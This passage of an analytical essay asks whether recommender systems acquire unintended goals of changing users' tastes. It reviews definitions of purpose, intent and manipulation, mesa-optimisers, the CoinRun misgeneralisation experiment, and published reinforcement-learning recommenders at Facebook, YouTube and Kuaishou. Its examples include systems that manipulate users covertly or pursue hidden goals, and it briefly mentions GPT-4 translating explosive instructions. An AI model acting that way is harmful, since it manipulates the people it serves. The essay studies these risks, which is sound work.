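By the definition of purpose given above, the planner narrows users' tastes in order to get clicks, and so does the value learner while it is still learning, but the feedback loop narrows them without that purpose. Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, which is whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects, classifies the three in the same way. The selected policy is harder to classify, because it was selected only because narrowing tastes increased clicks, yet it would keep narrowing them even if this no longer did.

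### What a selected policy is for

Philosophers of biology have long asked a similar question about organs. Larry Wright, in *Functions* (1973), proposed that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping is the heart's function. By the same reasoning, the function of the topic-repeating rule is to narrow tastes, or at least to get clicks by narrowing them.

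In 1976, Christopher Boorse objected to Wright's account with the example of a leaking hose. A scientist notices chlorine gas escaping from the hose, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak persists because it let out the gas, but nobody would call that its function. The feedback loop is similar. Football clips fill the man's feed today partly because yesterday's clips made him keen on football, so on a literal reading of Wright, even this loop has the function of narrowing his tastes.

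Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) avoids the problem by requiring a history of copying. Roughly, a thing has a "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier things that had some effect, and it exists because they had that effect. A company that tests a hundred rules and copies the winner to all its users supplies such a history. Nightly retraining also copies most of a model from one day to the next, but it does not select copies because they narrowed users' tastes.

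Premise 5 requires that selection favoured the policy because of its effect on users, and an A/B test does not usually establish this. Elliott Sober's *The Nature of Selection* (1984) describes a toy in which balls fall through sieves and only the smallest, which all happen to be green, reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. Similarly, a rule that repeats topics might win an A/B test because it narrows tastes or because people like to watch two related clips in a row, and the click totals would not distinguish these explanations.

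A further test could help show whether narrowing users' tastes contributed to the original rule's success. The company would compare that rule with one whose clips had the same immediate appeal but covered enough topics to keep tastes broad. If the new rule earned as many clicks over the year, narrowing would be a by-product and premise 5 would be false for this app. If it earned fewer, narrowing would be a plausible reason for the original rule's success. The company would also have to check that the two rules did not differ in some other way, such as how quickly users got bored.

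Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), set a stricter standard, based on what happens inside the system. A jay that has been sick after eating a monarch butterfly will avoid anything with similar wings. Some state in the bird's brain indicates that wing pattern, and learning has given this state control over the bird's movements because of what it indicates. Dretske denied that natural selection alone does the same for an instinct, because it explains why insects with a certain wiring exist, not why the wiring in a particular insect works as it does.

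By this standard the topic-repeating rule is like an instinct, because the testers chose among finished rules and nothing inside the winning rule learned anything. The value learner is more like the jay, but it may have learned little about people. Suppose a state in the learner indicates that the user has clicked on three football clips in a row, and training has linked this state to showing a fourth. Training recruited the state because it indicates a run of clicks. The state need not indicate anything about the user's tastes, so the learner could get clicks by changing those tastes without having any state that represents them.

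### Whether a history of selection amounts to a purpose

Someone who thinks the selected policy has a purpose can point out that the app would not contain this rule if narrowing users' tastes had not increased clicks. "It narrows tastes in order to get clicks" then correctly explains why the app contains the rule, just as "to pump blood" correctly explains why animals have hearts. Requiring an inner representation of the goal would also rule out much animal behaviour that people readily describe as purposeful, such as a spider building a web. Knowing how the rule was selected also helps with prediction, because a company that keeps running year-long tests on clicks will probably keep choosing rules of this kind.

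One objection to basing a rule's purpose on its history is that an engineer might have typed the same code on a whim. The two rules would always recommend the same clips to everybody, so having a purpose would make no difference to what a rule did. A defender can reply that functions are supposed to explain where a thing came from, and the two rules have different origins. This seems right, but it concedes that "function" and "purpose" are used to answer different questions. Russell's critics and supporters mostly want to know what a recommender would do next, for example if its users stopped responding.

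Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control* (2019), separates two processes that people call optimisation. A selection process can try out many candidates, score them and keep the best, as an evolutionary algorithm does. A control process has one world to act in and cannot take its actions back, as when a missile steers towards a target. The company's test performs selection on ranking rules, and the winning rule then has to act on real users. However hard the test selects, the winner may do no steering at all. The planner uses selection as a means of control, since it compares imagined sequences before it commits itself to one. (A real A/B test is itself partly control, because the people who received the 99 losing rules do not get their old tastes back.)

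Alexander Turner argues in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that reward in reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that this does not by itself make a trained system seek reward. For example, clicks could strengthen a recommender's habit of repeating topics, and it could then repeat them whether or not anybody clicks.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* discusses an experiment with the video game CoinRun that shows how this can happen. Researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they later put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still went to the end, as it had learned to do in training. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course for the coin.

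Turner's argument applies best to policies that turn a user's history directly into a recommendation. It applies less well to the planner, which scores each sequence by the clicks it predicts, and to a Q-learner that picks the item with the highest estimate of future clicks, because both choose partly by estimated reward.

Selection can therefore satisfy premise 5 without satisfying premise 6. The topic-repeating rule on its own has no purpose in the sense defined above. The rule and the company's testing together do respond to whether narrowing increases clicks, but this larger system includes the people who run the tests. If they know why the rule wins and keep it for that reason, the goal is theirs, so it is intended. If they keep testing but look only at the click totals, the system would favour narrowing because it increases clicks, and would stop favouring it if it no longer did, although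 no one in the company had chosen that aim.

### A test for tampering that also catches feedback

Kasirzadeh and Evans decide whether a recommender "exploits" user tampering by comparing its policy with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect later preferences. Their definition covers reinforcement learners, including one with a discount factor of 0, which considers only immediate reward. Such a learner can meet the definition merely by adapting to users whose preferences have changed.

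Suppose that all users of an app start with the same tastes and click on 45 per cent of football clips and 50 per cent of cookery clips. For the first month the app shows mostly football, which raises the rate for football to 55 per cent. Engineers then train a myopic learner on the last week's clicks, and it shows football because football now has the higher rate. If clips had no effect on tastes, the football rate would have stayed at 45 per cent, and the same training would produce a learner that showed cookery to a user with the same record. Because the two policies differ, the learner counts as exploiting user tampering, even though it gave no weight to future clicks.

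Kasirzadeh and Evans can exclude this example because they say that tampering must be "learnable" before it can occur. Learnability requires an instrumental goal to affect preferences, which a learner with a discount factor of 0 does not have. But the "exploits" definition doesn't include this requirement, and adding it would not solve the whole problem. A far-sighted learner might stand to gain by making people keener on cookery, fail to discover this, and show more football only because its users had drifted towards football. It would then meet both conditions without having used its ability to change tastes.

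A better comparison would let users' tastes change exactly as they did, but make the change happen whatever the recommender showed. (Psychologists use a similar method, the yoked control, in which a second animal receives the same shocks as the first but cannot affect them.) The myopic learner would have the same football fans as users and still show them football, so it would not count as tampering. But the far-sighted learner from the ten-round example showed item Y from the beginning, giving up clicks, because three showings gave the user a taste for Y. If he were going to acquire the taste after three rounds anyway, it would show him X until then.

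This comparison is feasible in a simulation, but nobody can change real users' tastes at will. The flaw in the definition does little to weaken the evidence from Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. Their Q-learner showed left-wing users right-wing articles that they rarely clicked on, and merely following users' changed tastes would not explain that.

### Defining intent for an algorithm

*The Reasons that Agents Act* defines intent using the same idea. An agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were it also guaranteed to cause that outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He would not light the fire if he were going to get the insurance money anyway, but he would still light it if her car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends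 to get the money but not to destroy the car.

Formally, an agent following policy π intends a set of outcomes O if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with O as π would have made it]

and no smaller set of outcomes meets the condition. (The full definition also lets O be part of a larger set, for an agent with several reasons, and restricts the outcomes to particular circumstances.) U is the agent's total reward. In the ten-round example, showing Y throughout earns 4.5 expected clicks. Showing X three times and then Y seven times earns only 3.9, because the user has not yet acquired the taste when Y first appears. If he is guaranteed to have it from the fourth round, the same sequence earns 5.4. Since 5.4 exceeds 4.5, a recommender that shows Y throughout because it maximises expected clicks intends to give him the taste. For a myopic recommender, U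 is the next click alone, so no guarantee about next month's tastes can make a less clickable item as good as a more clickable one. It does not intend to change those tastes.

This version of the definition depends on what the agent believes, which is hard to find out. Under a behavioural version, a system intends an outcome if it changes its policy when the outcome is guaranteed. The two versions agree for a system that responds optimally to every change in its world and switches policies only when it gains by doing so. Real systems do not meet that standard, and the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. More likely, it refused because the added sentence named the explosive and so drew attention to the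 danger.

A test on a recommender would face the same difficulty. To guarantee that a user's tastes were narrow, a researcher might give the ranking model a viewing history full of football. The model would change its recommendations, but only because the history is its input. The researcher would instead need to change how narrowing users' tastes affects the learner's reward during training and see what policy results.

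In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) starts from criminal law instead. An algorithm directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, foresaw by its own estimate that the action could cause it, and aimed at it. It also intends any result that is a necessary step towards an intended one. The planner meets these conditions because it foresees the narrowing and relies on it. The value learner is a borderline case. Ashton notes that a reinforcement learner without a model of the world may never predict the results of its actions, but that it still plans implicitly, because later rewards feed back into its estimates.

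The law also recognises oblique intent, which covers side effects that the actor regards as almost certain. A man who blows up a plane for the insurance money obliquely intends to kill the passengers, even if he would be glad for them to survive. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) proposes ways to add such cases to formal causal definitions. Suppose engineers gave a myopic recommender a module that forecast narrowing with near certainty, and the recommender still ranked by the next click. It would obliquely intend the narrowing under Ashton's definition, though not under the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act*.

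Ashton's account of direct intent also has a broader clause, under which a system counts as aiming at a result if it had an alternative that it predicted was less likely to produce that result. Almost any foreseen side effect that the system could have made less likely would then be directly intended, which would remove the distinction that premise 6 depends on. Ashton defends the clause as a reflection of what courts do, since they cannot observe a defendant's mind and have to infer his aims from his conduct, but also stresses that people can look inside an algorithm.

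A company might be in no better legal position if it deliberately never built anything that forecasts changes in taste. Its recommender would be unable to predict those changes, but courts have in some cases treated deliberate ignorance as equal to knowledge.

### Four marks of manipulation

A system can intend an outcome without doing anything wrong. *The Reasons that Agents Act* describes a recommender that can show comedy, drama or addictive content to a user who watches anything that suits his taste and anything addictive. The recommender earns the same reward either way and could intend to keep him watching in both cases, so distinguishing manipulation from good service requires a criterion beyond intent.

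*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four features used in definitions of manipulation. The paper is concerned with systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it.

- *Incentives.* A system has an incentive for some behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward in training. A recommender might lead a user into a long video series, for example, which he goes on watching because he has already put so much time into it. An incentive is not sufficient, since the system may never act on it. Nor is it necessary, since an untrained system could in principle manipulate somebody by chance.
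- *Intent.* One can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective. If a definition leaves intent out, it will count a system that hits on a harmful trick once while exploring at random. If it includes intent, investigators need a way to measure it, and there is no agreed one.
- *Covertness.* The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change him. If he is aware and agrees, this is persuasion, and if he is aware and does not agree, it is coercion. Simply asking users what they noticed is unreliable, because the question may prompt them to say yes.
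- *Harm.* The person would have been better off if the system had not acted. This requires a comparison with life without the recommender, which could mean a random feed, a feed in order of date, a competitor's feed or no platform at all.

The four video apps show why the marks of manipulation need to be judged separately. A user may be equally unaware of what is happening, and equally worse off, in all four, but only the planner clearly has intent. A system can also have both incentive and intent without being manipulative. One that picks mathematics exercises has an incentive to change what its pupils believe, and it would be useless if it did not act on that incentive.

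Carroll and colleagues suggest that recommenders may already have learned simple manipulative behaviour, such as promoting angry posts and clickbait. Consistent with this, platforms have had to demote such content deliberately. But they accept that social networks and the supply of content may be partly responsible. The incentive they describe also operates within a single step, so even a system that optimises only for immediate reward could respond to it. The behaviour would therefore be evidence that recommenders influence people for immediate reward, but not that they plan to change people over time.

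They also stress that describing a system as having intent does not excuse its designers. So deciding whether premise 6 is true does not settle who is responsible for what a recommender does to its users.

### A goal other than clicks

A ranking model might also be a learned optimiser with a final goal of its own, such as long sessions. Evan Hubinger and colleagues call such models mesa-optimisers in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). By their definition, a system is an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it.

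None of the four video apps has to contain such a model. The planner searches, but its engineers built the search and programmed it to count clicks. The CoinRun agent pursued the wrong thing, but this does not show that it searched for anything, since a learned habit of running to the right would produce the same behaviour.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training is more likely to produce a learned optimiser when a task is so varied that a compact search algorithm does better than a large stock of memorised responses. Search is less useful in a model that estimates the chance of one click on one item than in a system that must compose a long sequence of actions. A learned optimiser is therefore less likely in an ordinary ranking model, though still possible.

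To show that a ranking model had a goal, for example lengthening sessions, researchers would first have to find an internal quantity that tracked expected session length in more detail than the model needed to predict the next click. Carroll and colleagues cite studies that found comparable quantities in other systems. Agents playing capture-the-flag had patterns of activity that corresponded to the status of the flag, and there is evidence that a language model trained only on records of a board game kept track of the board. Because a model can track something without seeking it, the researchers would also have to find the model comparing several options by this quantity, and show that altering the quantity by hand changed the recommendations as the goal predicted. Finally, the model would have to keep lengthening sessions in a setting where this reduced the number of clicks.

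No such evidence appears to have been published for any ranking model, but outsiders can rarely examine deployed models, so little can be concluded about what they contain. Twitter had published parts of its algorithm by 2023 but not the weights of its models, which an investigator would need. Language models are easier to start investigating. Williams and colleagues could read their chatbot's written reasoning for signs of intent, although that reasoning may not have reflected how it arrived at its replies. A ranking model produces only scores, so any motives it has must be inferred from its internal workings and from experiments on its behaviour.

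## What deployed recommenders optimise and who chose it

Engineers at Facebook, YouTube and Kuaishou (a Chinese short-video app) have published papers on how they train their recommenders. The papers are relevant to two of Russell's premises: that the objective rewards responses over time (premise 1), and that a learner can detect the gain from changing users and credit it to the right recommendations (premise 4).

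Most recommenders in practical use were still myopic, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019). In 2022 Carroll and colleagues described training for long-term engagement as a growing trend. Companies tried the four systems in this table on real users.

| System | What earns reward | How far ahead it counts | What it knows of the user | Retraining | Reported gain |
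|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook notifications, 2018 | Interactions and activity, minus a penalty for sending | Long-term value; several weeks of data in a version for page administrators | Features of the person and of the notification | Daily | "Significant", with no figure |
| YouTube candidate generator, 2018 | User activity such as clicks and watch time | 4–10 hours | Sequence of past videos, with page, device and time | Continuous, on data less than a day old | 0.85% more viewing time, from one modification |
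| YouTube home-page ranker, 2019 | Engagement with videos | Up to N days | Past behaviour and responses, fixed attributes | Periodic | Longer engagement per session |
| Kuaishou ranking weights, 2023 | Short gaps between visits, plus watch time and interactions | Discount factor of 0.95 per session | Age, gender, location, usage statistics, last three requests | Throughout the test | App opened 0.45% more often, 0.2% more daily users |

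All four satisfy premise 1 to some extent, but they look ahead over very different periods and could learn different things about their users.

### Notifications at Facebook

Facebook used to decide which notifications to send by scoring each one with a weighted sum of predicted responses. The score missed effects that appeared long afterwards or that nobody could trace to a particular notification. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *Horizon*, describe its replacement for some types of notification. A neural network estimates Q(send) and Q(drop), the long-run reward from sending a notification and from discarding it. The system sends the notification if

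1 / (1 + e^−(Q(send) − Q(drop))) ≥ threshold

The engineers limited this freedom with a penalty for sending and a controller that adjusts the threshold to keep the new policy's mix of sending and dropping close to the old one's.

Before training such a system, Facebook's engineers can run a tool that checks whether reinforcement learning suits the problem. The tool looks for a feature of the user's state that depends on the system's actions and also predicts reward. If it finds none, a bandit algorithm would do just as well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the related point that reinforcement learning adds nothing to a supervised score if no feature of the present state helps predict the next one.

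The tool checks for a path from the system's action, through the user's state, to reward. Everitt and colleagues' criterion for an instrumental control incentive requires the same kind of path, so Facebook's engineers treat the possibility of such an incentive as a sign that the method is worth using. The incentive need not be to change users' tastes, because the relevant feature of the user's state could be how many notifications they have already had today, which the system certainly affects and which probably predicts whether they will open another.

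In Facebook's live test, the new policy performed as well as the old one at first, then overtook it as engineers retrained it each day on data it had generated. This supports premise 4, because the system was learning from the consequences of its own choices. But the old policy was a supervised system, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from planning and how much a myopic bandit would have achieved.

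### Two experiments at YouTube

Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, used REINFORCE to train one of the many candidate generators that supply videos to YouTube's ranking model. REINFORCE is a reinforcement learning method that makes a choice more likely the more reward follows it. The team added up reward over 4 to 10 hours, so a video could get credit for the rest of an evening's viewing but not for an interest that took a month to develop.

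YouTube's engineers also gave no reward for videos that users did not click, left those videos out of the policy's training signal, and assumed that they had no effect on the user's state. This design choice would have ruled out the detour through rarely clicked articles that Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender learned. A recommender built this way could still learn that watching one video leads to watching others, but not that people change because of what they scroll past.

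The reported gain of 0.85 per cent in viewing time came from a correction that adapts the method to recommending a whole page of videos instead of a single one. The versions with and without the correction used the same reward, so the gain does not measure the value of foresight. An earlier correction, for bias in the logs from previous recommenders, did not significantly change viewing time, though users watched 0.53 per cent more videos.

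Ie and colleagues made the more informative comparison. YouTube's home-page ranker scored videos partly by the engagement it expected from each one immediately. They replaced that estimate with one for engagement over as many as N days (they do not give the number), and kept the production model's network structure and inputs. If two visits occur at times t₁ and t₂, engagement at the later visit counts for

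γ^((t₂ − t₁)/c)

as much as engagement at the earlier one, where c sets the time scale. With γ = 0.9 and c equal to one day, for example, a visit three days later would count for 73 per cent.

For three weeks, a small fraction of users received the far-sighted ranking, and their sessions had more engagement than the control group's. Foresight very probably produced the gain, since little else differed, but the gain may have had nothing to do with users' tastes. In a simulation by the same team, a myopic recommender averaged 166.3 units of engagement per session and the best far-sighted one averaged 174.6. The far-sighted recommenders did better because they chose items that were better for users, by the simulation's own measure of quality, and users then stayed longer.

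### Shortening the time until users return

Kuaishou's system comes closest to the one Russell describes. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, trained it to minimise

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

where T₁ is the time between the end of the present session and the start of the next, T₂ is the following gap, and so on. They found that γ = 0.95 worked best. At that value the gap after 14 more sessions counts about half as much as the next one. For someone who opens the app twice a day, this is a week ahead. A month ahead, after 60 sessions, the weight is down to about 5 per cent. The system also receives a reward for watch time and interactions at each request, partly because the gaps alone give it so little to learn from.

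Kuaishou already had models that forecast eight responses to each video, such as a like, a comment or a long view. At each request, the learned policy gives each type of forecast a weight between 0 and 4, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted totals. The policy could learn to show a certain kind of user more videos that people comment on and fewer that people only finish. It has no direct way to show someone more football videos, so any strategy for changing tastes would have to be crude.

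Cai and colleagues tested the policy on live users against an automated search for good weights. The difference in how often people opened the app grew for about 80 days, rose sharply until day 100, and then levelled off at 0.45 per cent. Cai and colleagues interpret the climb as training gradually improving the policy, but users slowly forming a habit would produce a similar curve. Giving the finished policy to new users could separate the two explanations. The full difference should appear almost at once if the policy had improved, but build up slowly again if the old users had changed.

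They also used a simulator, fitted to logs from a public dataset of short-video viewing, to compare a version that considers only the next gap between sessions (γ = 0) with one that also considers later gaps (γ = 0.9). With γ = 0.9, the average gap was 1.961 days rather than 2.001, and the share of users returning the next day was 60.1 per cent rather than 59.6. Considering later gaps therefore brought a small gain, less than the team's other techniques added together. Neither comparison measured what users liked, so neither can show whether their tastes changed.

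### Ranking by prediction in 2026

Reinforcement learning has not replaced prediction. In the notes to its published code, X (2026) describes a feed that combines posts from accounts the user follows with posts that machine learning has found elsewhere. A transformer (the type of neural network behind most chatbots), adapted from xAI's language model Grok-1, uses the user's past engagement to predict how they will respond to each post. Each post's score is a weighted combination of these predictions, which is the traditional design. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), X released the code in January 2026, and the company's owner, Elon Musk, promised a new release every four weeks.

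Such a score is myopic, so the ranking step on its own does not meet premise 1. The score also does not show how people at X choose the weights or decide whether a new version is better. If they judge versions by how often users return over several months, the platform as a whole could meet the premise even though its model does not.

Researchers also continue to work on optimising over longer periods. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) takes the method that YouTube used and applies it to the reward from a whole session. The new policy has no access to live users and trains only on sequences that another policy generated. To correct for this, training reweights each recorded choice by how likely the new policy would have been to make it, compared with the old one. If the old policy almost never tried a strategy,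 there are few records of it to reweight, so it is hard for the new policy to learn an elaborate way of changing someone's tastes unless an earlier system happened to try something similar.

Together, the papers support premise 1 for some systems, mostly over hours or days, and support premise 4 more weakly. The learners can attribute later engagement to an earlier recommendation, but none of the published results distinguishes engagement gained by changing users' tastes from engagement gained by serving them better.

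### How A/B tests can select for changed tastes

An A/B test can favour a model for its long-term effects even if the model optimises only for immediate responses. Suppose a company compares two such ranking models. Users click on 40 per cent of what either one shows them, and at first they visit the app five times a week. Model A varies its topics and leaves users as they were. Model B repeats topics, and some of its users gradually become enthusiasts who visit more often, so average weekly visits rise by 0.01 every week.

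After one week the averages are 5.00 and 5.01. After 20 weeks they are 5.00 and 5.20, a difference of 4 per cent. The company sees no difference at any point if it judges the models by clicks per recommendation, but it keeps B if it judges them by visits after 20 weeks. Its engineers then develop new versions of B, test them the same way, and keep whichever brings people back most often. Model B still predicts only the next click, so its own training never rewarded it for turning people into enthusiasts. The population-based training in Krueger and colleagues' experiments automated this kind of selection.

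The selection works only if four conditions hold:

- The candidate models differ in how they change people.
- Each user stays with the same model, since a user who switched models every day would carry the effects of one into the results of the other.
- The company judges the models by something that changed users do more of, such as returning.
- The test lasts long enough for them to change.

Published tests vary a good deal in length. One of Chen and colleagues' tests lasted five days. Kuaishou's engineers tested *KuaiFormer* (2024), a model that retrieves candidate videos, for a week, and Ie and colleagues ran their test for three weeks. Cai and colleagues, also working on Kuaishou, followed users for more than 100 days and judged the result by app opens, daily users and retention after one and seven days. Their test could therefore have favoured a policy because it changed users, whereas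 the others had little time to do so.

A series of short tests cannot replace one long test. Chen and colleagues explain that once YouTube adopts an improvement, the new system supplies the training data for the next experiment, and later versions are no longer comparable with the earlier system. Suppose ten launches each make users slightly more obsessive. Every test compares a new version with the one just before it, on users whom all the previous versions have already affected. The company would see ten small gains but have no group of users who had missed all ten changes. The holdout experiments that Moehring and colleagues propose would preserve such a group.

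YouTube's usual arrangement also weakens the feedback loop between a new model and its training data. Chen and colleagues give the new model only a small share of users, so nearly all the data that both models learn from come from users of the old one. If the new model changes people, the change appears in the test results but barely in the training data until after the launch. At Facebook, the model retrained each day on data from its own users, so any change in them reached its training data almost immediately.

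### Whether the gain would be lost in the noise

One reader of Russell's book objected that it is hard to change people to make them more predictable, so any gain from doing so would be too small for today's algorithms to distinguish from noise. The reader added that serving people's present tastes would bring a much larger gain. Both claims are quantitative, so it is possible to estimate when they hold.

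Suppose a company puts n users in each of two groups and compares their average watch time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a relative difference d, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it needs roughly

n = 16 (s/d)²

where s is the standard deviation of watch time between users, divided by the mean. If s = 1, detecting a 1 per cent difference takes 160,000 users in each group and detecting a 0.1 per cent difference takes 16 million. These numbers are realistic for a large platform. The *KuaiFormer* test covered 10 per cent of users on an app with 400 million daily users. With 40 million people in each group the formula gives a detectable difference of about 0.06 per cent, and Kuaishou's engineers report that a gain of about 0.1 per cent is statistically significant.

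If a new model makes 1 user in 100 obsessive over a year, and those users end up watching 10 per cent more, average viewing will be 0.1 per cent higher at the end of the year. If that gain builds up steadily, how much of it a test detects depends heavily on how long the test runs.

| Length of test | Average gain by then | Users needed in each group | Chance of passing with 40 million in each group |
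|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.002% | 43 billion | 2.8% |
| 3 months | 0.025% | 256 million | 19% |
| 6 months | 0.05% | 64 million | 59% |
| 12 months | 0.1% | 16 million | 99% |

The last column assumes that the company launches a model if its measured gain is more than two standard errors above zero. A model with no effect would pass 2.3 per cent of the time. In a one-week test the taste-changing model passes barely more often than that, and no platform could recruit enough people to detect its effect. The objection is therefore right about one-week tests, but it fails for a year-long test on a very large platform.

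A company can also select for an effect it cannot reliably detect. The taste-changing model would usually fail the three-month test, but it would pass about eight times as often as a model with no effect. A company that tested hundreds of models this way would launch more taste-changing ones than chance alone would produce.

Averages also hide effects concentrated in a few users. If the system could identify susceptible users beforehand, it could compare results for them alone. Their watch time would be up by 2.5 per cent after three months, and detecting this would take 25,600 susceptible people in each group. A group of 2.56 million users would contain that many on average, whereas detecting the effect in the average for all users takes 256 million per group. Williams and colleagues' chatbot identified susceptible users from written descriptions. Kuaishou gave its retention policy users'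 age, gender, location and usage statistics, and trained separate policies for highly active and less active users.

Engineers can also reduce noise. Cai and colleagues note that social events, weekends and people's existing habits affect when they return. They therefore divide each user's actual time between visits by a predicted time, so that the policy is rewarded mainly for bringing people back sooner than predicted. They report that a change of just 0.01 per cent in retention is statistically significant on Kuaishou.

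The other half of the objection is stronger. In one week *KuaiFormer* raised watch time by 0.13 to 0.41 per cent in the three parts of the app where Kuaishou tested it. These gains are about 65 to 200 times the one-week gain from changing tastes shown in the table. When candidate models differ this much in how well they serve people's present tastes, that difference will decide nearly every short test. A model that changes tastes would win only if it was about as good at prediction as its rivals, or if the test ran for many months.

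A recommender can sometimes serve a taste and change it at the same time, as showing a football fan more football may do. If models are selected on immediate clicks, the objection defeats premise 5, that selection favoured the policy because it changed people, but does not affect premises 2 and 3.

### Which results the company intended

Even if a deployed system changes its users to increase their later engagement, it has an unintended goal only if the company did not want that result. A company *intends* a result if it chose the system to produce it and would consider the system a failure if it did not. It *foresees and accepts* a result if it expects it, does not want it, and launches anyway. A result is *unforeseen* if nobody responsible for the decision expected it.

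Designers clearly intend some changes in users. Cai and colleagues set out to make people open Kuaishou more often, and they succeeded. A user who develops a habit of opening the app at breakfast has changed in the way the objective specifies, so it would be odd to call this a hidden aim of the algorithm. It would be different if the user became obsessed with football and opened the app at breakfast because of that, since the objective doesn't include football or obsessions.

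YouTube's change from clicks to watch time is harder to classify because there are two explanations for it. Gamba and colleagues report both and point out that both could be true. The first is that clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, while watch time was a better sign that viewers had found something worth finishing. The second is that longer sessions meant more advertising. Under either explanation, YouTube wanted people to watch for longer, but longer sessions that viewers regretted would be a success only under the second.

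The clickbait that the change was meant to remove looks like an unwanted result of the earlier objective. Gamba and colleagues describe as unresolved whether optimising for watch time also has an unwanted result, by promoting videos that hold people's attention but that they do not value afterwards. If it does, the stated reasons for the change do not show whether anyone at YouTube expected it.

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", meaning posts that started conversations among friends and family. More conversation was the intended result. He also said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook, a side effect he accepted. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing internal documents, that Facebook's researchers had found publishers and political parties shifting their posts towards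 outrage because the new formula rewarded the comments and shares that outrage produced.

Nothing in Zuckerberg's announcement suggests that he expected this. According to the same reporting, though, staff later proposed remedies, and he resisted some of them because he worried they would reduce engagement. Once he knew about the outrage and kept the formula, he was accepting the outrage, whatever he had expected in 2018. The algorithm's aim had not changed. The case also differs from Russell's because the formula influenced publishers, who read their own statistics and adjusted what they wrote, so no algorithm had to learn how to change readers.

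Companies now have less excuse for failing to foresee that their recommenders will change users in some way. Carroll and colleagues argue that every recommender influences people's preferences, so anyone who chooses one is implicitly choosing how to influence them. An engineer who accepts this expects some effect without knowing which, so he does not necessarily accept every particular effect, such as a user's obsession with football. But if his company could have measured changes in users' tastes and chose not to, it is partly responsible for not knowing about them.

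*KuaiFormer* shows that a company can measure whether its recommender helps users discover new interests. Kuaishou's engineers tracked this alongside watch time, and it improved during their week-long test. This is some evidence that the model doesn't narrow users' interests, though a week is short and the people who defined the metric also built the model.

### Whether the agent is the company

On one view, the company is the agent and the recommender is a tool it uses to make money, so there is no need to look for a goal in the software. This fits much of what the engineers describe. In Gauci and colleagues' platform, a person types in the weights that turn raw measurements into reward, and can try a different formula without regenerating the data. YouTube's engineers decided against showing videos entirely at random because that would probably produce inappropriate recommendations. People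 at these companies also decide how long a test runs and which model wins. Gamba and colleagues go further and describe a platform's choice of metric as a political choice, embedded in the function that training optimises.

YouTube also passes the test for agency that Kenton and colleagues proposed. If watch time stopped bringing in advertising money, the company would presumably reward something else, but its ranking model would keep optimising for watch time until somebody intervened.

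Proponents of the opposing view point out that people choose few of the details. Nobody at the companies that run these systems decides, for example, that a certain kind of user should see more videos that attract comments on their fifth request of the evening. At Kuaishou, a learned policy sets the ranking weights for each request, and it replaced a method that was itself an automated search. Gauci and colleagues write that engineers could fully automate the search for good settings if they could reliably estimate from logs how a new policy would perform. Facebook's training jobs start each day from the previous day's network. X has removed the features that engineers used to design by hand, so its model relies on the record of what each user engaged with.

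These views conflict less than they seem to, because people mostly choose the goals and the learning process mostly finds the means. A firm might pay its sales staff by the number of contracts they sign, and one salesman might discover that he sells more by frightening elderly customers. The firm intended only the contracts, so calling him its instrument leaves out the fact that most needs explaining, which is that he chose to frighten people. The method remains his own if his manager looks only at the number of contracts, but the firm has accepted it if the manager finds out and keeps him on.

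Unlike a salesman, a recommender may have no intentions at all. When a company uses A/B tests to select among myopic models, its testing procedure determines the method, not the software. The case for an unintended goal in the software is stronger for a system such as Kuaishou's, where a learned policy adjusts its actions according to how soon people return. That system would have an unintended instrumental goal if three things were true: its choices brought people back by changing their tastes, it would choose differently if changing their tastes stopped bringing them back, and nobody at Kuaishou had asked for or knowingly accepted the change in tastes.

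The published evidence does not establish any of the three. Engineers at Kuaishou could investigate the first two by tracking the same users' tastes for several months under the learned policy and under fixed weights, and by retraining the policy with a reward that excluded any gain from changed tastes. The third depends on what people at the company knew when they launched the policy, and an experiment on users could not reveal that.

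## What studies of real users show

Kuaishou's engineers measured how often people returned to the app, not what those people wanted. The simulated users' tastes changed only because researchers had programmed them to change. The third premise of Russell's argument, that recommendations can change people in ways that make them respond more, therefore needs evidence from real users.

Studies of real users could show that changing a feed alters what people do, that it alters what they want or believe, or that a system alters people in these ways because doing so raises its score on its objective. Changes in behaviour are the easiest to show because platforms already log behaviour. To measure changes in opinion, researchers have to ask people, and only an unusual kind of experiment could show why a system caused those changes.

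### A reminder to go to bed

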